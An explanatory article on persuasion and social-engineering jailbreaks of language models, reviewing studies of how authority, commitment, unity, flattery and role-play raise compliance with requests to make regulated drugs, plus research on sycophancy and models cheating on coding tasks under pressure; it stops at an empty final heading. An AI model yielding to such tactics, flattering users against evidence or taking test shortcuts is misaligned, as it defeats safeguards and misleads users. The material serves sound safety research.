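# Social-engineering and persuasion attacks on approval-sensitive language models

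## What is social engineering of a language model?

In computer security, social engineering means getting past a system's defences by manipulating the people who work there. For example, a caller might pretend to be a flustered colleague to get a password from the help desk. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary as "an attempt to trick someone into revealing information" that can be used in an attack.

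Since about 2022, the target of social engineering can also be a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and give accurate answers, but users have found that they can change both behaviors through conversation. A request that failed a minute earlier sometimes succeeds after the user praises the model, claims to be a professor, pleads, or gives it a character to play. In this wider sense, social engineering means using social cues, without any technical exploit, to get a person or system to break its rules. A social cue is a part of a message, such as praise, rank, guilt or shared identity, that changes the social situation but not the content of the request.

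Social cues probably affect a language model in large part because of how developers build it.

### From text to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the procedure for readers without a technical background. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to lower −log p(actual next token | text so far). This quantity is zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Most of the text comes from the web. For example, 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion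 tokens, came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

Much of what people write is about people dealing with one another, so a model that predicts text well has to predict how people behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and believes. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to produce in this way personas. By the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, the model has also been trained on many exchanges in which a compliment, a title or a plea comes just before someone agrees to a request.

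Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than following instructions, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it, by the same prediction method, on instructions paired with good replies. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was trained on roughly 13,000 such demonstrations, and newer models often train on millions, some of them machine-written.

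Demonstrations teach the model what a reply looks like but not which of two decent replies is better, so developers also collect comparisons. Human raters rank several replies to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Given a prompt and a reply, it returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer the reply. The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable, within limits that preserve its command of language. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Others use a second AI system to rank the replies.

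This procedure rewards what raters prefer. Accuracy counts to the extent that raters notice and value it, and tact and agreement can count too. Barolo observes that the process naturally encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or giving way to a user when the evidence does not warrant it.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train models to refuse during post-training, since pretraining does not aim at refusals. The simplest way is to add harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, to the demonstrations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, which reported that when only about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

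The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released versions from each stage of training, so outsiders can see when the model learns to refuse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares these versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After training on demonstrations, the ordinary instruction-following version did so 3.0% of the time. Preference training with DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it part of the way, to 3.9%. A second test, AILuminate, shows the same pattern with a larger rise after the demonstrations. The rate there was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after demonstrations and 9.8% at the end. Nearly all of the improvement came at the demonstration stage, but each stage used different data as well as a different method, so the comparison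 can't show which of the two was responsible.

*RISA* (2026) describes earlier work in which too much safety tuning led models to refuse harmless prompts. So a developer cannot just train a model to refuse more often, and the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

Often a harmful request differs from a legitimate one only in why the user is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, and how brittle this made them. In one example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a request for exactly the same technical information when the wording suggested harm. Relying on apparent intent invites social engineering because the user supplies most of the evidence for it.

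For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training to judge the model's reply instead of the user's request. The reward for a reply is r = h × s, where h scores its helpfulness and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. A plainly unsafe reply gets no reward, however much it would please the user, while a partial answer that stays within policy can still score well. In a controlled comparison, this training improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad ends and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. Under the policy, the model should still disengage when a user expresses a clear intent to do harm.

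### Jailbreaks, technical and social

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are technical, such as when a program searches for a string of characters that is meaningless to a reader but gets the model to answer when added to a request. Others hide the request in odd spellings or encodings. Social engineering instead uses sentences that would make sense to a person and might well work on one.

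*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. The persuasion family covers appeals to authority, emotion, past cooperation and urgency. The impersonation family covers attempts to give the model a role, or to present the request as part of a story or a piece of research. Attackers combine these families, and they don't always succeed in one message. The 1,364 attack conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected from 48 master's students averaged about three adversarial messages each. Role-play has the longest popular history. In 2022 and 2023, users shared "Do Anything Now" prompts that told ChatGPT to play an unrestricted character, and *Olmo 3* (2025) still lists a set of them among its routine safety tests.

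In practice, the two kinds of attack differ mostly in who can carry them out. Searching for character strings takes software and some skill, but anyone can try flattering a model. For this reason, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) calls the weakness "sociological, not technical." Detection differs too, because a filter that looks for gibberish won't flag an ordinary polite sentence.

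Researchers measure an attack by the compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model does what the user asked. This rate depends on how a study counts partial answers. Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues graded replies as no, partial or full compliance, with "partial" for replies that gave some of the answer but withheld the details that would make it usable. The rate alone also says little about persuasion, because models grant some bad requests without it. Meincke and colleagues therefore matched each persuasive message with a control message of similar length, tone and context that lacked the persuasive cue. The difference between the two compliance rates is the effect of the persuasion, which was 16 percentage points overall in their main study.

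### Seven principles of influence

The persuasive messages in that study came from a list that social psychologists have used for decades. Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the study, set out six principles of influence in his research on why people say yes to requests, and later added a seventh, unity. *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) illustrates the original six for managers. The page *The Science of Persuasion* on his website, Influence at Work, and the Paychex podcast interview *The Seven Core Principles Behind the Art of Influence* (2021) give more examples.

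| Principle | The tendency in people | An everyday example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | They follow credible experts. | A hospital hung its physical therapists' diplomas on the wall, and patients' compliance with their exercises rose by 34%. | Cialdini |
| Commitment | They stay consistent with what they have already said or done. | Of residents who had signed a petition for a charitable cause, 92% later gave money to it, against a little over half of the others. | Cialdini |
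| Liking | They say yes to people they like, especially those who resemble or compliment them. | Business students who first looked for something in common reached a deal 90% of the time, against about 55% for those who went straight to business. | Influence at Work |
| Reciprocity | They repay what they receive. | A charity enclosed free address labels with its appeal, and the response rate went from 18% to 35%. | Cialdini |
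| Scarcity | They want more of what they can have less of. | Concorde ticket sales took off the day after British Airways announced the end of its London–New York service. | Influence at Work |
| Social proof | They do what similar people do. | Restaurants marked some dishes as among their most popular, and orders for those dishes rose by 13 to 20%. | Paychex |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group. | People answer a survey more willingly when it comes from a university in their own state. | Paychex |

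These stories for business readers make clear what the seven words mean. Several are each based on a single experiment, and the percentages don't show how strong each principle is in general.

Cialdini has explained the principles of persuasion in two ways. In 2001 he wrote that persuasion appeals to "deeply rooted human drives and needs". His website describes the principles as shortcuts that spare busy people from weighing everything. Both explanations can apply to people, but only the second may apply to a language model. People often follow rules of thumb such as deferring to experts in what they write, and a model trained to predict text could learn these rules without having the needs behind them.

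Only some of the seven principles have much to do with approval. Liking and unity depend on being on good terms with someone, but scarcity doesn't have to. A closing date on a sale works just as well on a customer who doesn't care what the seller thinks of him. So a model's yielding to scarcity or authority doesn't show that it is sensitive to approval.

### What "approval-sensitive" means

An approval-sensitive model is one whose output shifts with signs of a person's approval or disapproval, whatever the cause. The term describes behaviour only. To see whether it applies, a researcher keeps the request fixed, varies the praise or displeasure around it, and looks for a change in the reply. A model that drops a correct answer when the user is annoyed by it qualifies, and so does one that grants more after a compliment. At least three different causes could lie behind such a result:

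- Imitation: the model produces a social response because it fits the text or the character, with no goal of winning approval.
- A trained disposition: training strengthened a habit because it earned approval, although the model does not pursue approval.
- A drive: a lasting internal state makes approval, or acceptance by a person or group, a goal that the model pursues by varied means and at some cost.

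People can be agreeable for the same range of reasons. An actor can play an ingratiating man, a shop assistant can say yes from long habit, and a lonely newcomer can agree with everyone because he badly wants to be liked. The three may look the same to an observer. It is still unclear which of these reasons apply to today's models. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the essay by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether post-training also gives a model "goals beyond plausible text generation".

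Anyone defending a model needs to tell the three causes apart because they can lead to different behaviour on cues that the testers didn't think of, which an attacker is free to try. A model acting from habit might respond only to the kinds of praise that appeared in its training, and a model imitating a character might stop when the scene changes. A model with a drive for approval could respond to anything that promised approval, including offers that were never tested. Two models could therefore get the same score on a standard set of flattering messages but respond differently to an unfamiliar one.

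Research on refusals gives some reason to take this seriously. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training models to refuse, on three open models, and found that the method changes how a model computes a refusal internally. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) is more directly relevant. It compared two copies of one model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were web text for one and safety-related text for the other. Both copies then received the same later training. In one version of the experiment, the web-text copy lost more of its refusals on every benchmark, by 2.3 points overall. In another, where the later training consisted of arithmetic puzzles, the safety-text copy again lost far fewer. The 2.3-point gap is small, and it concerns refusals under further training, not flattery. Still, the two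 copies responded differently to the same later training because of their earlier training.

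## Do ordinary persuasion techniques make models grant requests they should refuse?

Yes, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the request and the exact wording. Across 126,000 conversations, Meincke and colleagues (PNAS, May 2026) found that persuasive messages raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. Two earlier studies reported far larger numbers, partly because they counted differently and partly because they made different requests.

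### Earlier tests

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences and had a language model rewrite harmful requests using each one. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but answered some of the rewritten ones in all 14 risk categories. Logical argument and appeals to authority generally worked better than threats, though the best technique varied with the kind of request. In a second experiment, persuasion eventually got Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grant at least 92% of 50 requests. Two early Claude models granted none of them in three rounds.

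The 92% reported by Zeng and colleagues is the share of requests for which at least one message got a harmful answer, not the share of messages that did. They allowed up to ten rounds of all 40 techniques, or 400 messages per request. A model that complied with one message in a hundred, independently each time, would score about 98%. They compared their method with other attacks, but not with sending the plain request 400 times. The figure therefore measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds, but not how much of that success comes from persuasion.

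*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) compared each persuasive message with a matched control. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated local anaesthetic. They tested seven persuasion principles, with 1,000 conversations for each combination of principle, request and message version, or 28,000 in total. The model complied 33.3% of the time with the control messages and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive ones. The researchers noted that this effect was about ten times the size of those typical in social-science experiments on people.

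Persuasion's average gain in compliance fell from 39 to 28 percentage points in a wider test that added three insults and two drugs, in a pool of 70,000 conversations. A pilot tested the larger GPT-4o on 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle. In 12 of them, the model always complied even without persuasion, and in another 10 it never complied. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If the other 22 count as no change, the average gain across the pilot is about 6 points.

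### The 2026 study

For the main study, Meincke and colleagues moved to three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each request was for help making a regulated substance. To avoid hand-picking convenient examples, the researchers started from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated chemicals, grouped the substances by type and tried every candidate in a pilot. They kept only those the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, then drew one from each of six groups: anabolic steroids, opioids, stimulants, barbiturates, benzodiazepines and precursor chemicals.

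Each principle again had a persuasive message and a matched control. The 126,000 conversations consisted of 500 for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions. Another language model graded the replies as no, partial or full compliance. Two human raters checked a sample of these grades, and their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the sample had 70 conversations, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Random grading errors are unlikely to explain the result, though, because errors that fall equally on both versions make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

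The table gives the rates for each principle, pooled over all models and substances. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Principle | Control | With the cue | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.62 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.51 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.50 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.42 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.45 |
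| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.39 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.74 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the finding doesn't depend on one developer's model. One of the seven principles, commitment, accounts for about a third of the total gain. Without it, the average gain is about 12 points instead of 16.

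Sixteen points is also well below the 39 points in the preliminary study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the preliminary study's older model, which did no reasoning, and to its request for an insult, which was an easier request. Because the model and the request both changed, the comparison can't show how much reasoning helped.

### Percentage points and odds

The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio divides the odds with the cue (p₁) by the odds without it (p₀):

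OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

For liking, the odds rise from 0.235 (0.19/0.81) to 0.351 (0.26/0.74), a ratio of about 1.5. For unity, they rise from 0.299 to 0.818, a ratio of about 2.7, and for commitment, they rise from 0.887 to 4.88, a ratio of about 5.5.

Percentage points and odds can rank two effects differently because a point changes the odds more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by only 1.04. In the table, scarcity beats liking by 9 points to 7, but liking has the slightly higher odds ratio because it starts from a much lower rate. (The published rates are whole percentages, so rounding alone could account for this particular reversal.)

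The choice of measure matters most for requests that a model almost never grants. If persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.9, as it did overall in this study, a compliance rate of 1% would rise by less than one percentage point. But an attacker who kept asking would need a little over 50 attempts on average instead of 100.

Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance, which slightly overstates the odds ratio of 1.9. The effect in a single case can be much larger than the average. According to the same article, a unity message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%, an odds ratio of about 30, compared with 2.7 for unity overall.

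### How much depends on the wording

Compliance with the seven control messages in the table ranged from 19% to 57%, even though all seven were tested on the same three models, with requests for the same six substances and no persuasive cue. This 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle, including commitment. So details of a message unrelated to the cue, such as the scene it sets, can affect these models' compliance as much as persuasion does.

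This makes it less clear that persuasion helps an attacker. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish for commitment, the control is the bare request. If that holds for all six substances, the bare request worked 47% of the time, and the messages that used authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all did worse. Praise raised compliance from 19% to 26% compared with a similar message without praise, but simply asking would still have worked more often. Comparing a persuasive message with a matched control can't show whether it works better than a plain request.

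Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, argues that persuasion techniques should always be compared with asking directly. In an experiment on nine models, Jordan sometimes asked a neutral factual question on the same topic before making the request. All nine models were then less likely to grant the request than when Jordan asked directly, by 18 points on average. Using those conversations as the control would have overstated the effect of the technique under test by the same amount.

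Wording mattered even more in the preliminary study. GPT-4o mini explained how to make the anaesthetic in 0.7% of conversations after one control message and in 99.9% after another. The second was the control for liking, the technique that uses praise, so compliance with this request was already near its maximum and praise did not raise it. When the request was for an insult, praise raised compliance from 28.3% to 49.6%.

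With 9,000 conversations on each side, Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of each pair of messages very precisely, but more conversations wouldn't show how a different compliment or appeal to authority would have done. The researchers told Dolan that they had to make their cues subtler for newer models, because compliance plummeted when a model detected a tactic. A clumsier user might therefore get a smaller effect, or the opposite one. Meincke and colleagues also warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles.

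### Which requests, and what counts as compliance

The choice of substances also limits how far the 16-point average increase generalizes. Meincke and colleagues left out everything that the models always refused, which may include the most dangerous substances. This was a sensible way to look for an effect, since a compliance rate near the middle can move in either direction, but the average doesn't carry over to requests outside that middle range. In the GPT-4o pilot, 10 of the 49 combinations stayed at zero compliance with or without persuasion. Within the middle range, compliance started highest for the precursor chemical and lowest for the opioid and the stimulant, and persuasion raised it for each substance.

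Dolan describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", so they include partial answers, and the share of replies that someone could have followed is lower than 51.3%. It may be lower still, because the scale measures how specific a reply is, and a specific reply can get the chemistry wrong. All the messages were in English.

### Praise, kinship and commitment

Even allowing for the wording, the results don't fit well with the idea that these models give in mainly to win approval. Praise, the cue closest to approval, produced one of the two smallest gains. This may be partly because praise is easy to spot, since the models sometimes remarked on the flattery in their reasoning.

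Unity, which also involves being on good terms with someone, produced the second-largest gain and is the best evidence on the other side. In the published example, though, the message gives the model a character to play and makes the person asking that character's relative instead of a stranger. The message doesn't offer the model itself any acceptance, and the question may just look more innocent coming from a relative.

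In the preliminary study, the message did address the model directly and claimed a family-like closeness to it. Compliance rose from 2.1% to 46.5% for the insult request and from 29.6% to 54.2% for the drug request. Such a claim can therefore have a large effect, at least on an older model.

Lennart Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that a model was more likely to do something if they said that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This is also evidence against the explanation that models comply because they wish to belong, at least among other AIs. It is roughly what one would expect from a model that learned social proof from human writing, in which people follow other people.

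Commitment, the strongest principle, probably has little to do with approval. The user first makes a related request that the model will grant, then makes the real one. A person may agree to both to seem consistent. A language model might do so simply because it produces likely continuations of a transcript, and once the assistant has answered one chemistry question, it is likely to answer the next.

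Some details of the experiments support this explanation. Jordan points out that Meincke and colleagues scripted the model's earlier compliance, so the transcript contained a compliant answer whether or not the model would have given one. On GPT-5 mini, this raised the share of requests that the model did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. People would hardly feel bound by a promise that someone else had written for them, but a model that continues text processes a scripted turn in the same way as one it generated.

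Commitment also seems to depend on that earlier turn. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) tested the seven principles on six open models, but put each principle into a single message. With no previous answer to continue, commitment was only a matter of phrasing, and it ranked fifth or sixth of seven on every model.

Jordan's neutral questions lowered compliance, which also fits the idea that a model carries on as it began. The request that followed them was for a critical opinion, and a model carrying on from neutral questions would have stuck to neutral facts. If any friendly exchange made a model more obliging, the questions should have raised compliance.

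This evidence is inconclusive because the first request in the commitment messages also changes the topic of the conversation and may make the user look like someone with an ordinary interest in chemistry. The bare control holds neither of these constant. A better test would keep the first request the same and vary only whether the scripted answer to it helps or refuses. If the gain comes from the model's own previous turn, it should disappear when that turn is a refusal.

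### Do other models respond in the same way?

The most effective persuasion principles vary by model. In Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's comparison of six models, scarcity worked best on three, authority on two and unity on one. Authority ranked last for Llama 3, although it ranked third for the older Llama 2. Only reciprocity was weak on nearly all the models, ranking last for five of the six. The ranking was quite different in the Wharton study, where scarcity had little effect. Differences in the models or the messages could explain this.

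For their overall success rates, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam counted a request as a success if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, but they gave the original request only one attempt. The success rate rose from 19.4% to 71.7% for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and from 0.8% to 29.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Trying the original request seven times would succeed at most seven times as often as trying it once. For Phi-4 that would be at most 5.6%, so persuasion must account for most of the increase. For Vicuna, the extra attempts alone could explain the increase.

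The three models in the Wharton study are their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, but larger models can also be persuaded. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, found that a leading model playing the user could persuade other leading models to write essays that they refuse to write when asked directly.

Jordan also tested larger and newer models, and the results differed sharply between them. The experiment used the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for less. Cialdini and colleagues reported in 1975 that the technique raised compliance among people from 16.7% to 50.0%, though later reviews found a much smaller effect. Each of Jordan's 60 requests was for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Models often decline to give such opinions, although doing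 so is hardly dangerous.

| Model | Direct request | After refusing a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |

Compliance also rose in three other Claude models, by 14 to 26 points. Among the three models that had yielded to all seven principles in the Wharton study, Claude Haiku 4.5 became less compliant, and the changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant. So a model that yields to one set of persuasion techniques may resist another, or even comply less when it is used.

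A general wish for approval doesn't explain these results well either. A model that wanted to be liked should be more willing to agree right after refusing someone. Four of the nine models were, but three were less willing. Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy of its previous turn, so the outcome depends partly on whether the refusal also covers the smaller request. This is close to the explanation for commitment, except that the previous turn was a refusal instead of an answer. This tendency doesn't account for the difference between developers, which Jordan treats as a separate reaction to having a refusal in the conversation.

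The technique did not work on a second set of requests, which Jordan took from public tests of when models refuse, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. None of the six models tested on them became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5 became 13 points less compliant. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan then had 265 of them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts. Changing what was asked for removed nearly all of the refusals, which persuasion had barely reduced.

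## How do flattery, emotional appeals and personas move a model?

The persuasion experiments above mostly counted refusals. Studies of flattery and emotional appeals more often score a model's answers, and a few record what an agent did with its tools. The results depend on which of these is measured. Flattery and requests for reassurance can make a model more agreeable, but there is less evidence that they get it to break a safety rule. Telling the model which character to play seems to change its answers more than flattery or requests for reassurance do.

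### Flattery and agreement

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested one small open model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, on 948 short scenes in which someone is under pressure to go along with a view that may be wrong. For example, a manager presents misleading quarterly results and asks an employee to sign off on them. The scenes cover eight kinds of pressure: authority, emotional manipulation, social consequences, flattery, the risk of conflict, group conformity, reciprocity and moral reframing.

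Gemma answered each scene in character. Three characters were sycophantic, one out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. A fourth was balanced and honest, and a fifth put accuracy above everything else. GPT-4o mini then graded the replies on six qualities, including agreement, flattery and giving way under pressure. Jain and colleagues combined the grades into a sycophancy index from 0 to 1.

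Flattery and appeals to status produced the highest scores, reaching 0.99 for the approval-seeking character. Moral reframing produced the lowest scores for all three sycophantic characters.

This is limited evidence about flattering a model, because the praise is aimed at a person in the story. In one scene, a doctor compliments a patient who has private doubts about her treatment, and Gemma replies as the patient. So the study measures how the model portrays a flattered person. The index also counts compliments in the reply, and people often return a compliment when praised. A flattering scene could therefore raise the score without changing anyone's opinion.

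Praise had a much weaker effect on refusals in the Wharton study, raising compliance by only 7 percentage points. The two results are compatible because agreeing with someone is different from breaking a safety rule. Developers train models specifically to refuse certain requests, and a compliment doesn't make a dangerous request any safer.

This explanation fits a case in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which a researcher praised an AI agent's technical ability and challenged it to forge the sender of an email. The agent refused, and refused again when the researcher called the task a harmless exercise. By contrast, the security vendor Mindgard, in its own account from May 2026, *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, says flattery was one of several pressures that together got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce harmful material.

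### Do different pressures work through different pathways?

Jain and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens inside the model. As Gemma processes a scene, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. For each scene, the researchers subtracted the numbers for the balanced character from those for a sycophantic one. Since the scene is the same, the difference is due to the character.

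The three kinds of sycophancy were much easier to tell apart from these internal states than from the replies. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier could separate them without error. GPT-4o mini, which saw only the text, picked the right one of the five characters 57.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Flattery mainly shifted the model's state in the directions associated with the approval-seeking character, while group pressure shifted it in those associated with warmth and conflict avoidance.

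Each character came with different instructions, and the classifier might have detected those instead. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 new scenes without any character description. A new classifier still told the three kinds of sycophancy apart with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each kind had its own type of scene, such as a vulnerable person looking for reassurance, a chance of promotion or a hostile opponent, so the new classifier could have scored well by recognising the type of scene. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the text may explain the separation.

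A better test was to train a classifier on the characters and apply it to the new scenes. After the researchers corrected for a constant shift caused by the character descriptions, the classifier was 58.3% accurate at layer 18 and 81.7% accurate at layer 22, compared with 33.3% by chance. So the model's internal representations of the two situations probably have something in common. Shared vocabulary could explain part of this, because the descriptions and the scenes both deal with things like recognition and backlash.

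Two further experiments tested whether the directions affect what Gemma writes. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced about 98% of the shift that the full character produced. But removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The model apparently has other ways to produce the same behaviour, so blocking one pathway might not prevent it.

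Jain and colleagues also argue that ordinary post-training makes a model conflict-avoidant instead of approval-seeking. Their evidence is that the balanced character's internal state was closest to the conflict-avoidant character's in 84.7% of scenes. If this were right, it would count against approval-seeking as the main explanation of sycophancy.

The argument is not very convincing, though. One of the three sycophantic characters had to be closest to neutral, and the conflict-avoidant description was the mildest, changing the model's state only slightly, so it would have been closest whatever the character's motive. The balanced character's replies also most often resembled those of the approval-seeking character, which is evidence against the argument. All of these results come from a single model.

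### Distress and requests for reassurance

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tests social cues more directly by putting them in the user's own message. It uses three sets of personal questions, with each question written in eight versions. One version was neutral, six added that the user was confident, unsure, upset, in need of reassurance, backed by other people or doubted by them, and one asked the model to judge independently. Nine open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered every version.

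What counts as a sycophantic answer depends on the set:

- Statements: the model agrees with a claim that rests on an unsupported assumption, such as a guess about someone's motives.
- Disputes: the model sides with a person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.
- Advice: a GPT-4-based judge decides that the reply endorses the user's view uncritically. The judge matched human labels 86.4% of the time in a check of 500 replies.

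Huang and colleagues measure two things. Baseline sycophancy is the share of sycophantic answers to the neutral version. The sensitivity score measures how much the answers change between versions of the same question. The eight versions form 28 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which one answer is sycophantic and the other isn't. If m of the eight answers are sycophantic, this gives

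sensitivity = m(8 − m) / 28

The score is 0 if the model always agrees with the user or never does. It is 0.25 if one version gets a different answer from the rest, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.57 when the answers split four to four. The researchers average the score over all the questions.

A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. On the advice questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a baseline of 66.9% but a sensitivity of only 0.124, which is what it would score if one version got a different answer on about half of the questions. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had a lower baseline on the statements, 50.3%, but a sensitivity of 0.234. An attacker would have more to gain from social cues with the second model, though the first endorses more bad ideas without any encouragement. (The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is more sycophantic overall.)

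A high sensitivity score isn't always bad. One of the eight versions includes a request for an independent judgement, and a model that becomes less sycophantic in response gets a higher score. The direction of each change therefore matters too. Huang and colleagues examined it in a smaller check, in which they also reworded the cues. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of sycophantic answers relative to the neutral version.

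| Cue | Statements | Statements, reworded | Disputes | Disputes, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| User is upset | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| User asks for an independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that requests for reassurance and emotional pressure both often increase sycophancy. In these figures, however, requests for reassurance have a much larger effect. When the user was upset, sycophancy barely changed for the statements and rose by only 5 or 6 points in the disputes.

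One likely reason is that a user who asks for reassurance shows which answer they want, while a user who only says they are upset doesn't. A model trained to be helpful could treat that preference much like an instruction, so the larger effect may have less to do with emotion than with the clear preference. The results for the statements support this, since asking for independence lowered agreement by nearly as much as asking for reassurance raised it. The disputes fit less well, because the request for independence had only a small effect there. A model sensitive to approval would also respond more to a request for reassurance, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

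The reply format may also have inflated the effect. For the statements, the model could only write that it agreed or disagreed. A person who thought a worried friend was mistaken would usually say something kind before disagreeing, but the model couldn't do that in a one-word answer.

### Does emotional wording change performance?

Some users add emotional phrases to ordinary questions, hoping to get better answers. Recent evidence suggests this makes little difference to accuracy. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested short emotional openings on standard benchmarks and found an average effect close to zero. Stronger emotional language had only a slightly larger effect on answers to medical exam questions.

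The average is near zero partly because small gains on some tasks and models cancel small losses on others. Results were fairly stable on arithmetic and medical questions but varied more on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, where a person's feelings can be relevant to the answer. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results, in which distress affected judgements about personal disputes but hardly affected agreement with the statements.

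*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also found small effects on questions from a sycophancy test. Encouragement improved accuracy by 2.2% when people wrote it and by 0.6% when a language model wrote it. Angry additions lowered accuracy by 0.1%, which is too small a change to support the paper's suggestion that the model gives up accuracy to please a frustrated user. The difference between the two sets of encouraging phrases is larger than the effect of the model-written set, so the exact wording may matter as much as the emotion.

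Emotional pressure may matter more when a model can cheat on a task. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave small models coding tasks that they could not solve honestly under the stated constraints. After a first attempt, each model received its test results with a follow-up message in one of eight emotional tones, including calm, urgency, a threat to cancel the project and the attention of senior colleagues. The paper reports measurable shifts in behaviour, but the messages differed in more than tone. The calm message included a request for a truthful answer, while one of the pressing messages included permission to take a narrow shortcut. A model that took the shortcut may have been responding to the permission rather than the pressure. A cleaner experiment would give the same permission, or none, in every tone.

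### An agent under blame

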